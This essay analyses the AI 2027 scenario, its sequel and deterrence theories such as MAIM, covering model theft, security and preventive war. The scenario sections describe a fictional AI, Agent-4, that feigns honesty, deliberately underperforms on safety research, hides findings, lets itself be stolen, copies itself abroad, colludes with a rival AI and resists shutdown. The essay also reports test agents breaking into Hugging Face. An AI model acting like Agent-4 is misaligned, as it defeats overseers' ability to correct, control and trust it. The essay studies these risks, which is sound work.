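In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the theft lets China maintain "near-parity", but the scenario's figures suggest that it keeps China in the race without closing the gap in what the two sides know. In mid-2026, AI assistance makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research about 1.5 times as fast as the ordinary speed, so a six-month lead is worth about nine months of ordinary progress. By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's research has been running at 10 to 25 times the ordinary speed, so those two months are worth 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress.

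DeepCent falls behind mainly because it has about half as much compute as OpenBrain, and many of its chips are older and harder to use together. Russia gains even less from espionage. It tries and fails to steal Agent-2. Its spies regularly obtain algorithmic secrets, but it has no major AI project that could use them.

### Retaliation and secrecy

The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the company closes most of the high-capacity connections out of its data centres. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do little immediate damage, because China has moved 40% of its AI compute to a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station and cut the zone's outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres. Concentrating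 the chips in one place has protected them from hackers but would make such an attack simpler.

Secrecy had already limited how many people understood what OpenBrain was building. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify in their notes that 200 OpenBrain employees, 50 officials and several Chinese spies know Agent-2's full abilities. Only 10 of the 200 employees work on preventing misalignment. China knows more about the model than Britain, one of America's closest allies, whose AI safety institute knows nothing about it. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment.

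Dean forecast how security would change over the period, applying RAND's five levels separately to weights and to algorithmic secrets. To reach a level, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker.

| Dean's forecast for the leading American company | December 2024 | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level of weights | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
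| Security level of secrets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff with access to important recent secrets | 1,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, people leaking to China | 5 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dean extrapolated the number of spies from a rate of 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, which he doubled for 2026. He rated secrets as harder to protect than weights because they are so small. He counts a theft of secrets as successful if the thief gets more than one kilobyte of the month's most important ideas, whereas stealing weights means moving terabytes. Dean describes the difference as about a millionfold, but his own example of one kilobyte against two terabytes is a factor of two billion.

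After the theft, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. Some foreigners lose their places, as do employees who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they will become whistleblowers. The new rules remove some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous model, while the last spy working for China keeps reporting to Beijing until August.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for such measures in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He warned that the laboratories' security was so weak that they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that they could not withstand a state's intelligence services without government help. He also argued that a secure lead would give the leading country time to work on safety. *AI 2027* supports this last argument, since the theft leaves OpenBrain with less time to respond when its next model turns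 out to be misaligned. But it also gives more weight than Aschenbrenner did to a drawback of locking down a laboratory.

### The committee's choice

By September 2027 OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. OpenBrain rewarded it in training for succeeding at difficult tasks but could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so Agent-4 has learned to appear honest while pursuing its own aims. It intends to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

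The safety team has two kinds of evidence that Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity, is misaligned. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing it badly. Tools that read the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But these tools often raise false alarms, so neither result is proof.

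A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The concerned researchers want to stop using Agent-4, return to Agent-3 and build a successor whose reasoning people can inspect, even if it is less capable. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that, with DeepCent two months behind, a pause would give away America's lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or quickly negotiated a treaty. The chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

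In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick changes, and the warning signs disappear only because Agent-4 has become more careful, but the company's leaders conclude that they have dealt with the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which officials and generals find so useful that they keep giving it more authority. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the US president refuses because America is winning. The American and Chinese AIs encourage an arms race and then arrange a peace under which a single AI, Consensus-1, replaces them. Consensus-1 serves the interests of the two AIs that made it and kills humanity in 2030.

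In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee first cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers. They put the same questions to isolated copies, which contradict one another because they cannot agree on a story. The existence of many copies therefore helps the people trying to control the system. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding its findings about how AI systems work, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

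The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so DeepCent begins to catch up. In November the president makes five other American companies close their projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead, but with five times as much compute as DeepCent it slowly pulls ahead again. The committee can risk shutting down its best model because America has chips in reserve. A country with one good model and no spare chips would find the same decision much harder.

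China meanwhile runs a misaligned model of its own. American diplomats offer to prove that it is misaligned if they can examine its weights, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. Secrecy protects the model from theft, but it also keeps outsiders from warning its owners about it. The Chinese AI later makes a secret deal with the American one and betrays the Chinese government. Humanity survives under a world government that America controls, and a small committee has enormous power over the AIs. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending because it seemed most plausible to them, and the slowdown ending because it seemed the most likely way for humans to stay in control, but they do not recommend either.

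### A model that lets itself be stolen

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, published a sequel in 2026, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Its author, who signs as Steven, had help from Kokotajlo and Lifland. He changed two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 does not accept being shut down.

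China steals Agent-2 as before. Competition also pushes companies to release their models sooner, and one model causes four deaths in a hospital after removing a safety check from medical software. The deaths alarm the public and Congress before Agent-4 appears, so the government acts more quickly when evidence against Agent-4 emerges. One competitor, Elaris Labs, has put more effort into reliability and has an aligned model, Elara-3. Having several developers raises the chance that at least one succeeds at alignment, and also the chance that at least one fails.

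Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its aims. If it escaped on its own, it would have little compute and no powerful allies, and it could not justify itself if OpenBrain noticed. It therefore lets the next Chinese theft attempt succeed and hides the evidence. DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned, agrees to work with it. The thieves do not know they had help, and their superiors believe they have gained an American secret.

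The president orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 after Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other and human experts judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned. China freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then the model has placed others elsewhere. It publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American development continues.

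The crisis ends in a treaty, and governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months to enforce it. The three AIs also secretly divide the rest of the universe, with a quarter going to Elara-3 and its human allies. Kokotajlo comments that the events seem a little too fast and too optimistic, although his group's exercises often produce similar events.

In the sequel, Agent-4 keeps running after it is shut down in America and China, because it has copies where neither government can reach them. Bombing a data centre does not stop it either. Any government can obtain Agent-4, but it is not loyal to any that uses it. The author could reach a peaceful ending only by giving the remaining powers something to bargain over.

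### Objections and replies

Readers asked why China would steal a model only once. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that Agent-3 is about ten terabytes, so a similar theft would take more than three months once OpenBrain has closed most of its fast connections. A much larger operation might still work, but American intelligence expects to detect it in advance. In an online discussion, one of the group said they could easily have decided that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. They settled on one theft partly because China was only two or three months behind, so a second would gain it too little to be worthwhile.

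That reply is reasonable for a ten-terabyte file. But a researcher who commented on a draft thought China would probably steal the results of the later stages of training and also steal the full weights again. Newer models might be smaller, and thieves might compress them more, so limits on outgoing data would give less protection. Another reader raised distillation, but it would help DeepCent less than it might seem, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 and Agent-4 and their answers to itself. From July 2027, outsiders can use only the cheaper Agent-3-mini.

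The objection to the slowdown ending is more damaging. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *AI 2027* asked why an AI better than any human at research would let people cut its shared memory without resisting. Kokotajlo's group replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. They added that trying to escape would be very risky, and that if Agent-4 could talk the committee out of restricting it, the result would be the race ending, which they had already written.

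The reader replied that doing nothing was also risky for Agent-4, and asked how anyone could secretly prepare the restriction when Agent-4 ran the company's cybersecurity. One of the group called this the best objection they had received, but noted that players in their exercises had not tried the strategies the reader suggested. In the sequel, Kokotajlo agrees it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" and thinks it would probably find some way to resist. This makes the slowdown ending less likely, but if a model may resist being shut down, its developer has a reason to act earlier, while the model is weaker, rather than to keep using it.

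It is harder to settle whether an AI would benefit from being copied. In their notes to the original scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland judged that Agent-4 would probably be better off not escaping, since OpenBrain might eventually notice and Agent-4 could gain power by staying where it was. American officials in the story nevertheless fear that a rogue AI might ally with a foreign power. The notes compare such an alliance to that of Hernán Cortés, who destroyed the Aztec capital with an army mostly of its local enemies. A theft makes such an alliance easier, because the thief supplies the computers and has a reason to conceal what happened.

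Being stolen would do little for an AI if its captors could retrain it as they liked. In the sequel, Agent-4 can prevent further training from changing its aims, so it can pursue them whoever has a copy. Developers have not seen an ability that strong in real models, and research on removing safeguards suggests that a thief can cheaply change at least some of a model's behaviour. Even so, a company that has an AI guard its own weights is relying on that AI to try to stop thieves.

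A LessWrong reader also questioned the dates, finding that the model behind them gave similar answers almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. A member of the group first defended the model, then agreed that it behaved unreasonably when the starting ability was very low. The mistake affects when the theft might happen more than whether it would. Another reader warned that if the story convinced the Chinese government that American chips would decide the race, China would have a reason to blockade Taiwan at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they hope the events they describe do not happen, but their warning could still persuade a government that it is in a race.

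### The dated claims in December 2026

The theft of Agent-2 was forecast for February 2027, so nobody could yet judge that forecast in December 2026. Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in June 2026, but his warning is hard to test because a spy who stole a training method would leave little public evidence. In Dean's poll of 27 people at a security workshop in November 2024, 78% agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's weights before 2030, and 7% disagreed. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most people do.

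Dean's security levels for December 2026 are also hard to check because companies publish too little about who can access their weights and secrets. The expected Chinese lag of about six months is easier to compare with evidence. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. This is consistent with the scenario but is only a rough test of it. The availability of these models also limits what a thief would gain, because a rival could get a previous-generation model for free.

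*AI 2027* was wrong about the structure of the industry. It put the fictional company OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of everyone else, but by the start of 2026 several American companies were competing closely, which is why the sequel has three. A thief therefore has several targets of similar value and needs only one of them to have poor security. Any company that wants to pause has to worry about domestic rivals as well as China.

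Secrecy failed earlier than in *AI 2027*, and in a different way. In that scenario, the public first learns of a misbehaving model from a leaked memo in October 2027. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and informed the police, days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. The scenario's 250 insiders who know about Agent-2 could keep a model's abilities secret only while the model stayed inside the company's computers.

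The companies' reaction also differed from OpenBrain's. In the scenario, trailing companies ask for regulation in July 2027, and OpenBrain, the leader, uses its influence with the president to block it. In July 2026, Fortune reported that the laboratories wanted the government to step in. They asked for a neutral way to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to every company at once, because a company that slowed down alone might lose ground to less careful competitors. In the scenario, that concern is the argument for continuing to use Agent-4, while the real companies cited it as a reason for government intervention.

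The AI Futures Project made a similar proposal that month. According to Axios, it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe the accompanying scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement by AI systems. Each country would have to let the other confirm what its data centres were doing while protecting the model weights inside them from theft.

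## Strategic theory on whether a rival would steal, sabotage or wait

In *AI 2027*, China waits for a better model, steals it, and then comes under American cyberattack. Deterrence theorists analyze such choices by asking what a state would lose if a rival were first to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work). They also ask whether stealing the rival's work, sabotaging it or waiting would leave the state least badly off.

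### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage an advanced AI project, or at least threaten to. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a government holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to wreck the project before it is complete. They think this deterrence will arise without anyone planning it, but that states will have to work to keep it stable.

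The possible attacks range from espionage to open conflict. A state begins with espionage, because it has to know what a rival is building and where. It can then move to covert sabotage. A blackmailed insider might tamper with the weights or the training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet worm secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges. If that fails, the state can launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, which the victim would almost certainly notice. The next step is physical strikes on data centres, and the last is wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is serious.

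Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights at the same level of escalation as covert sabotage, although theft helps the thief catch up and sabotage slows the victim down. A state that mainly fears domination might settle for either.

They think even a determined government would fail to shield its project. No state can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and burying one would add years to its construction and divert money from chips. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the largest data centres give off too much heat to go underground easily. Burying a data centre also would not stop a hacker or a disloyal employee, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A developer could eventually fix many of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and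 money that its competitors were spending on better models.

This argument depends on the less escalatory options, covert sabotage and cyberattacks, remaining usable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI might make networks and staff much easier to monitor. If it did, those options could stop working. A state that wanted to halt a rival would then have only missiles left, so every threat under MAIM would be a threat of war.

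Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to leave their projects open to attack, within limits. They propose building data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and distinguishing destabilising projects from ordinary commercial AI, so that states don't attack commercial services by mistake. In time, states could verify where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja also ask governments not to fortify their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They expect states to need this arrangement only for some years, until they can build one that is easier to verify.

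### What a rival can see

A state cannot sabotage a project in time unless it knows roughly how far along the project is. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that a state would know this. American intelligence might notice China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing scheme, mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, and start a needless conflict. It might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had won.

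Chips and buildings are easy to count from outside, but Arnold thinks that algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, and satellites can't photograph those. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too short for a government to gather intelligence and decide what to do. Foreign spies have at least a dozen American frontier laboratories to watch, but lax security there makes their job easier than that of American spies in China. Each government also has good reason to spread false reports that its own work is going badly.

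Spying itself could cause trouble. A spy who has learned how close a rival is to superintelligence has probably also learned something about how to get there, so the target may not be able to tell monitoring from theft. Better information also doesn't necessarily make a race safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites an early mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which knowing too much about a rival's progress made catastrophe more likely, because the competitors skimped on safety.

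Arnold worries most about a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack if it thinks a breakthrough is near, and so decides to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but reply that it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Arnold also cites Bostrom's fastest case, in which AI leaps ahead within minutes, hours or days, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months or years.

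Poor visibility would be a problem in any race, but it still undermines MAIM as a prediction, because states that cannot tell which projects are close to success will sabotage the wrong ones, or none. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to improve visibility through inspections, which states would accept to avoid sabotage. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but giving only his own views, David Abecassis argues that this is circular. A state wins the right to inspect by threatening to attack when its rival crosses a line, but it needs the inspections to know when the rival has crossed it. It could instead threaten something else, such as ordinary industry, but he can think of no precedent for such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and build up to formal inspection, which could work if the spies can already see enough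 to make the first threats believable.

### Why the nuclear comparison misleads

Nuclear deterrence does not need such careful timing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why with a short calculation. Suppose a state is considering a first strike on a nuclear-armed rival. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys the rival's weapons before the rival can use them, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of mounting the attack. The state breaks even when

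V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

and has a reason to attack only if success is worth more than that. Take invented values of 100 for D and 10 for I. A strike that works nine times in ten is worthwhile if success is worth about 22. For a strike that works one time in ten, success has to be worth 1,000. Hidden submarines and mobile launchers keep π small, so neither side attacks, and a state that does nothing is safe.

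Doing nothing is less safe in a race to superintelligence than it was in the Cold War. The leader can dominate the follower if it controls its AI, and if nobody controls the AI, the follower suffers along with everyone else. Under the model's assumptions, the follower cannot retaliate afterwards because the leader is by then out of reach. The follower has to act before the leader finishes, so observation matters much more than it did in the Cold War.

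Wildeford and Delaney based part of their case against MAIM on differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. They doubted that retaliation would be reliable, or that a victim could always tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid. They say MAIM needs no retaliation because it relies on pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur may be. But if the developer blames the damage on a faulty chip or a bad training run, it will try again.

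Hendrycks and Khoja quote three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who argue that the threat of a maiming attack gives a government little reason to stop its AI project. The government loses the project whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack. Since the costs are "essentially the same", it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. In a nuclear crisis, by contrast, a government can save its cities by backing down.

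Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money on defences, and might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". At that point, however, the threat extends beyond the AI project. To make continuing worse than stopping, a rival has to threaten strikes or wider hostilities, with the risk of war that the lower rungs of the ladder were supposed to avoid.

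The RAND researchers also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think the phrase describes the bid for dominance and that resisting such a bid is self-defence. In a real crisis, each government would probably describe its own project as defensive and its rival's as the bid for dominance.

### Red lines and delays

Abecassis tests MAIM against a checklist of conditions for deterrence drawn from earlier work. The threatening state must clearly communicate a red line and be able to monitor whether the target crosses it. The target must believe that the state can and would carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target would gain by crossing the line, and the target must take such harms and gains into account.

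The clearest red line in MAIM is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. AI research is also automated gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. States cannot easily ban the dangerous abilities and allow the useful ones, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has even less information. By October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, thought that the early stages of a self-reinforcing loop had arguably begun, given how much AI engineering depended on coding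 agents.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits in continuing talks and, if talks failed, use a small attack to show a rival that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability in all areas) would not deter anyone.

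The limit on attacking power grids is vague but holds. The vagueness is about how much damage is too much, and everybody understands that blacking out a country is hostile. A company that trains a better programming assistant, however, has done nothing hostile and may not know that a foreign government thinks it has crossed a line.

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Malware meant to destroy hardware would have to work on different companies' equipment, and operators could cut the power before it spread everywhere. He concludes that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. A leader who believed that victory meant permanent security would be unlikely to give up over a delay, although a cautious one might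 not want to risk a huge investment on the project succeeding despite sabotage. Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor. This would postpone some of the benefits of AI along with the dangers.

### The leader's dilemma

Most of the debate over MAIM concerns what the lagging state would do, but in *The Manhattan Trap* Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman consider the leading state. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then ask how rivals would treat an American project if both were true.

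If rivals can steal the project's results, they can keep pace, and the United States gains little from having paid for the research. If they cannot, they have a motive to attack before the project is finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stays limited. Better security therefore makes theft harder but gives rivals more reason to attack. It may also make an attack easier, because concentrating the project in one guarded place gives them a single target. Katzke and Futerman add that intense surveillance of staff could put off talented researchers, and that even the Manhattan Project leaked.

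"The Manhattan Trap" describes three conditions under which a leader could avoid the trap, and finds none promising. Rivals might not have understood what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing and the United States has no reason to race them. The leader might hide its progress, but rivals can watch its power use, supply chains, building work and researchers. Or rivals might think they have a good chance of winning and prefer not to risk a war, but that requires a very close race, in which nobody can spare time for safety.

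Hendrycks and Khoja recommend a different policy but agree that failed theft could lead to attack. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

In practice the dilemma is less clear-cut. A successful thief may still fall behind, as China does in *AI 2027*. A rival may also know less than Katzke and Futerman suppose. It would probably notice so large a project, as they argue, but Arnold is probably right that it could not tell how close the project was to success. A government with only that much information would have good reason to fear that success was near.

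Katzke and Futerman think that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back so long as the other does, and they do not conclude that a race is inevitable. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The payoff for racing alone is low because it could bring war, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

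The threshold is low because of the payoffs chosen. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would have to be more than 50% confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race regardless, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that trusts its own engineers to control the AI may well see the payoffs that way.

Even a government that would rather hold back needs some assurance that its rival is doing the same, so restraint depends heavily on verification. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy. Abecassis sees dangerous abilities as a by-product of general progress. The industry of 2026 fits his description better, because the coding agents that companies sell to customers also help to build the next models.

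### An invented example

Invented numbers can illustrate the choice between stealing, attacking and waiting. Suppose a rival believes it has a 0.5 chance of being dominated by the leader, which it would count as a loss of 100. Theft would remove that danger with probability 0.7. An attack would remove it with probability 0.6, but would also have a 0.4 chance of causing escalation, which the rival would count as a loss of 60.

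| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 × 100 | 50 |
| Steal | 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 | 15 |
| Attack | 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 | 44 |

Stealing is initially the rival's best choice. If the leader improves its security until theft succeeds with probability 0.1, the expected loss from stealing rises to 45 (0.5 × 0.9 × 100). Attacking then becomes the best choice, with an expected loss of 44.

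The leader has gained very little from its better security. Its chance of ending up dominant was 15% when the rival relied on theft and is 20% when the rival attacks, but an attack also carries a 40% chance of escalation.

But the rival prefers attack by a single point, and small changes reverse the result.

| Change to the example with tight security | Wait | Steal | Attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
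| None | 50 | 45 | 44 | Attack |
| Theft succeeds with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1 | 50 | 42.5 | 44 | Steal |
| Attack succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6 | 50 | 45 | 49 | Steal |
| Escalation costs 100 instead of 60 | 50 | 45 | 60 | Steal |
| The chance of domination is 0.4 instead of 0.5 | 40 | 36 | 40 | Steal |
| The chance of domination is 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 90 | 81 | 60 | Attack |

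Setting escalation at 60 treats it as less bad than domination. A government that expected a nuclear exchange might well disagree, and if it considered the two equally bad, it would not attack. The rival's estimate of the danger matters even more. If the rival puts the danger at 0.9, attacking is by far the best choice. If it put the danger at 0.125, as it might if it doubted both the technology and the leader's intentions, the expected loss would be 12.5 from waiting and 29 from attacking.

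Stealing does well in the table partly because the example assumes no penalty for a failed theft. With tight security and the original numbers, an expected penalty of more than 5 for getting caught would make theft worse than waiting. The example also assumes that a successful theft or attack ends the danger permanently. If a stolen model would soon go out of date, or an attack would only delay the leader, the probability of success should be lower.

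The rival could also try theft first and attack only if it failed. With tight security, its expected loss would be 0.9 × 44, or 39.6, which is lower than with either method alone. This works only if the rival learns in time that the theft has failed and the attempt does not put the leader on guard. Under those conditions, better security does not stop the rival from attempting theft, and it makes an attack more likely to follow.

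### How a leader might reassure its rivals

In the example, attacking is better than waiting only if the chance of domination is above 0.4. A leader could remove that reason for war by persuading its rival that the chance is lower, without having to prove its good intentions beyond doubt. Patell and Guest use a three-stage model to examine how the United States could do this.

At the start, the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader gives up an amount m to send a signal. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If there is no war, the leader obtains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive leader gains V_D from dominating the rival, while a restrained one gains nothing. The rival loses V_B if the leader dominates it, which is more than it would lose in a war.

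The leader can't show good faith simply by spending money now. An aggressive leader gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a war, because it can dominate the rival afterwards, so it will spend any amount that a restrained leader would. Payments due later fail for the same reason if the leader has to make them however it behaves.

A signal can work if the leader is penalized only for breaking its promise. Patell and Guest show that both kinds of leader will keep the promise if the penalty, m, is at least as large as the gain from domination, V_D. The rival still does not know which kind it faces, but it does not need to, because even an aggressive leader would do better by keeping its word.

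A penalty that large is hard to find. A president who breaks a public promise loses reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for defeating an adversary, and foreign governments would have little power to punish a country that dominated them. Patell and Guest think a more promising option is a deposit that the leading country would forfeit if it broke its word. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

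Even a very large deposit might seem small to a country that AI had made much richer, and that country might be able to take it back by force. Patell and Guest tentatively suggest depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. If the leader gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. A long enough delay might still help by giving the rival time to catch up.

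Leaders also change. A penalty that would restrain the president who accepts it might not restrain a successor, or the same person after a taste of overwhelming power. If p is the probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive and ignores the penalty, the rival will refrain from war only if

p ≤ c / V_B

If the rival would lose 100 from being dominated and 25 from war, it can tolerate a one-in-four chance of betrayal. It will tolerate a higher chance if it fears war more.

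The most ambitious proposals would make domination impossible rather than just unattractive. Engineers might build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. These would reassure a rival only if it were sure that the known systems worked as described, that nobody had retrained them, and that there were no secret ones. Each side would also push for triggers that it secretly knew how to fake.

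More ordinary measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Some of these measures could backfire. For example, new rules for secret programmes that develop AI-designed weapons would reassure a rival about how the United States would govern such weapons, but could also lead the rival to think the weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest think that restraint would be hard to demonstrate to a rival already convinced that America will gain a decisive advantage and use it, but they are more hopeful about a rival that has doubts. American rhetoric has not encouraged those doubts. Katzke and Futerman point to an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

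### Doubts about preventive war

Rendall and his co-authors argue that a country racing to superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. They note that states have gone to war before when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons to doubt that AI would lead to such a war. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. The two countries with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over an activity that looks harmless.

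Intelligence services already spy on foreign technology, and military hackers already prepare attacks on it, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national security analysts are aware of the argument about superintelligence, and assume that their Chinese counterparts are too. These are good reasons to expect espionage and some covert sabotage, but much weaker evidence that a head of government would order a missile strike on a nuclear power.

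Rendall and colleagues do not rule out such a strike. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But a government that feared for its nuclear forces might be quick to fire in a crisis even if they were safe. Taiwan makes a crisis more likely because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is in dispute.

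Scepticism about superintelligence makes preventive war less likely, but it also makes governments slower to guard against an AI that escapes control. Warning them about that danger might therefore make them more afraid of each other. Rendall and his co-authors do not think China is yet determined to race, and they want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to work on AI safety, both alone and with others.

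Some of MAIM's critics at RAND have also looked for ways to make an attack less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War and recommends making the AI industry more resilient instead of racing. This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable so that no bid for dominance can succeed. A country that followed Frelinger and Mueller might strengthen its data centres so that attacking them would gain nothing, and a rival that believed in MAIM could interpret the work as the start of a bid for dominance.

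## What players do in crisis exercises

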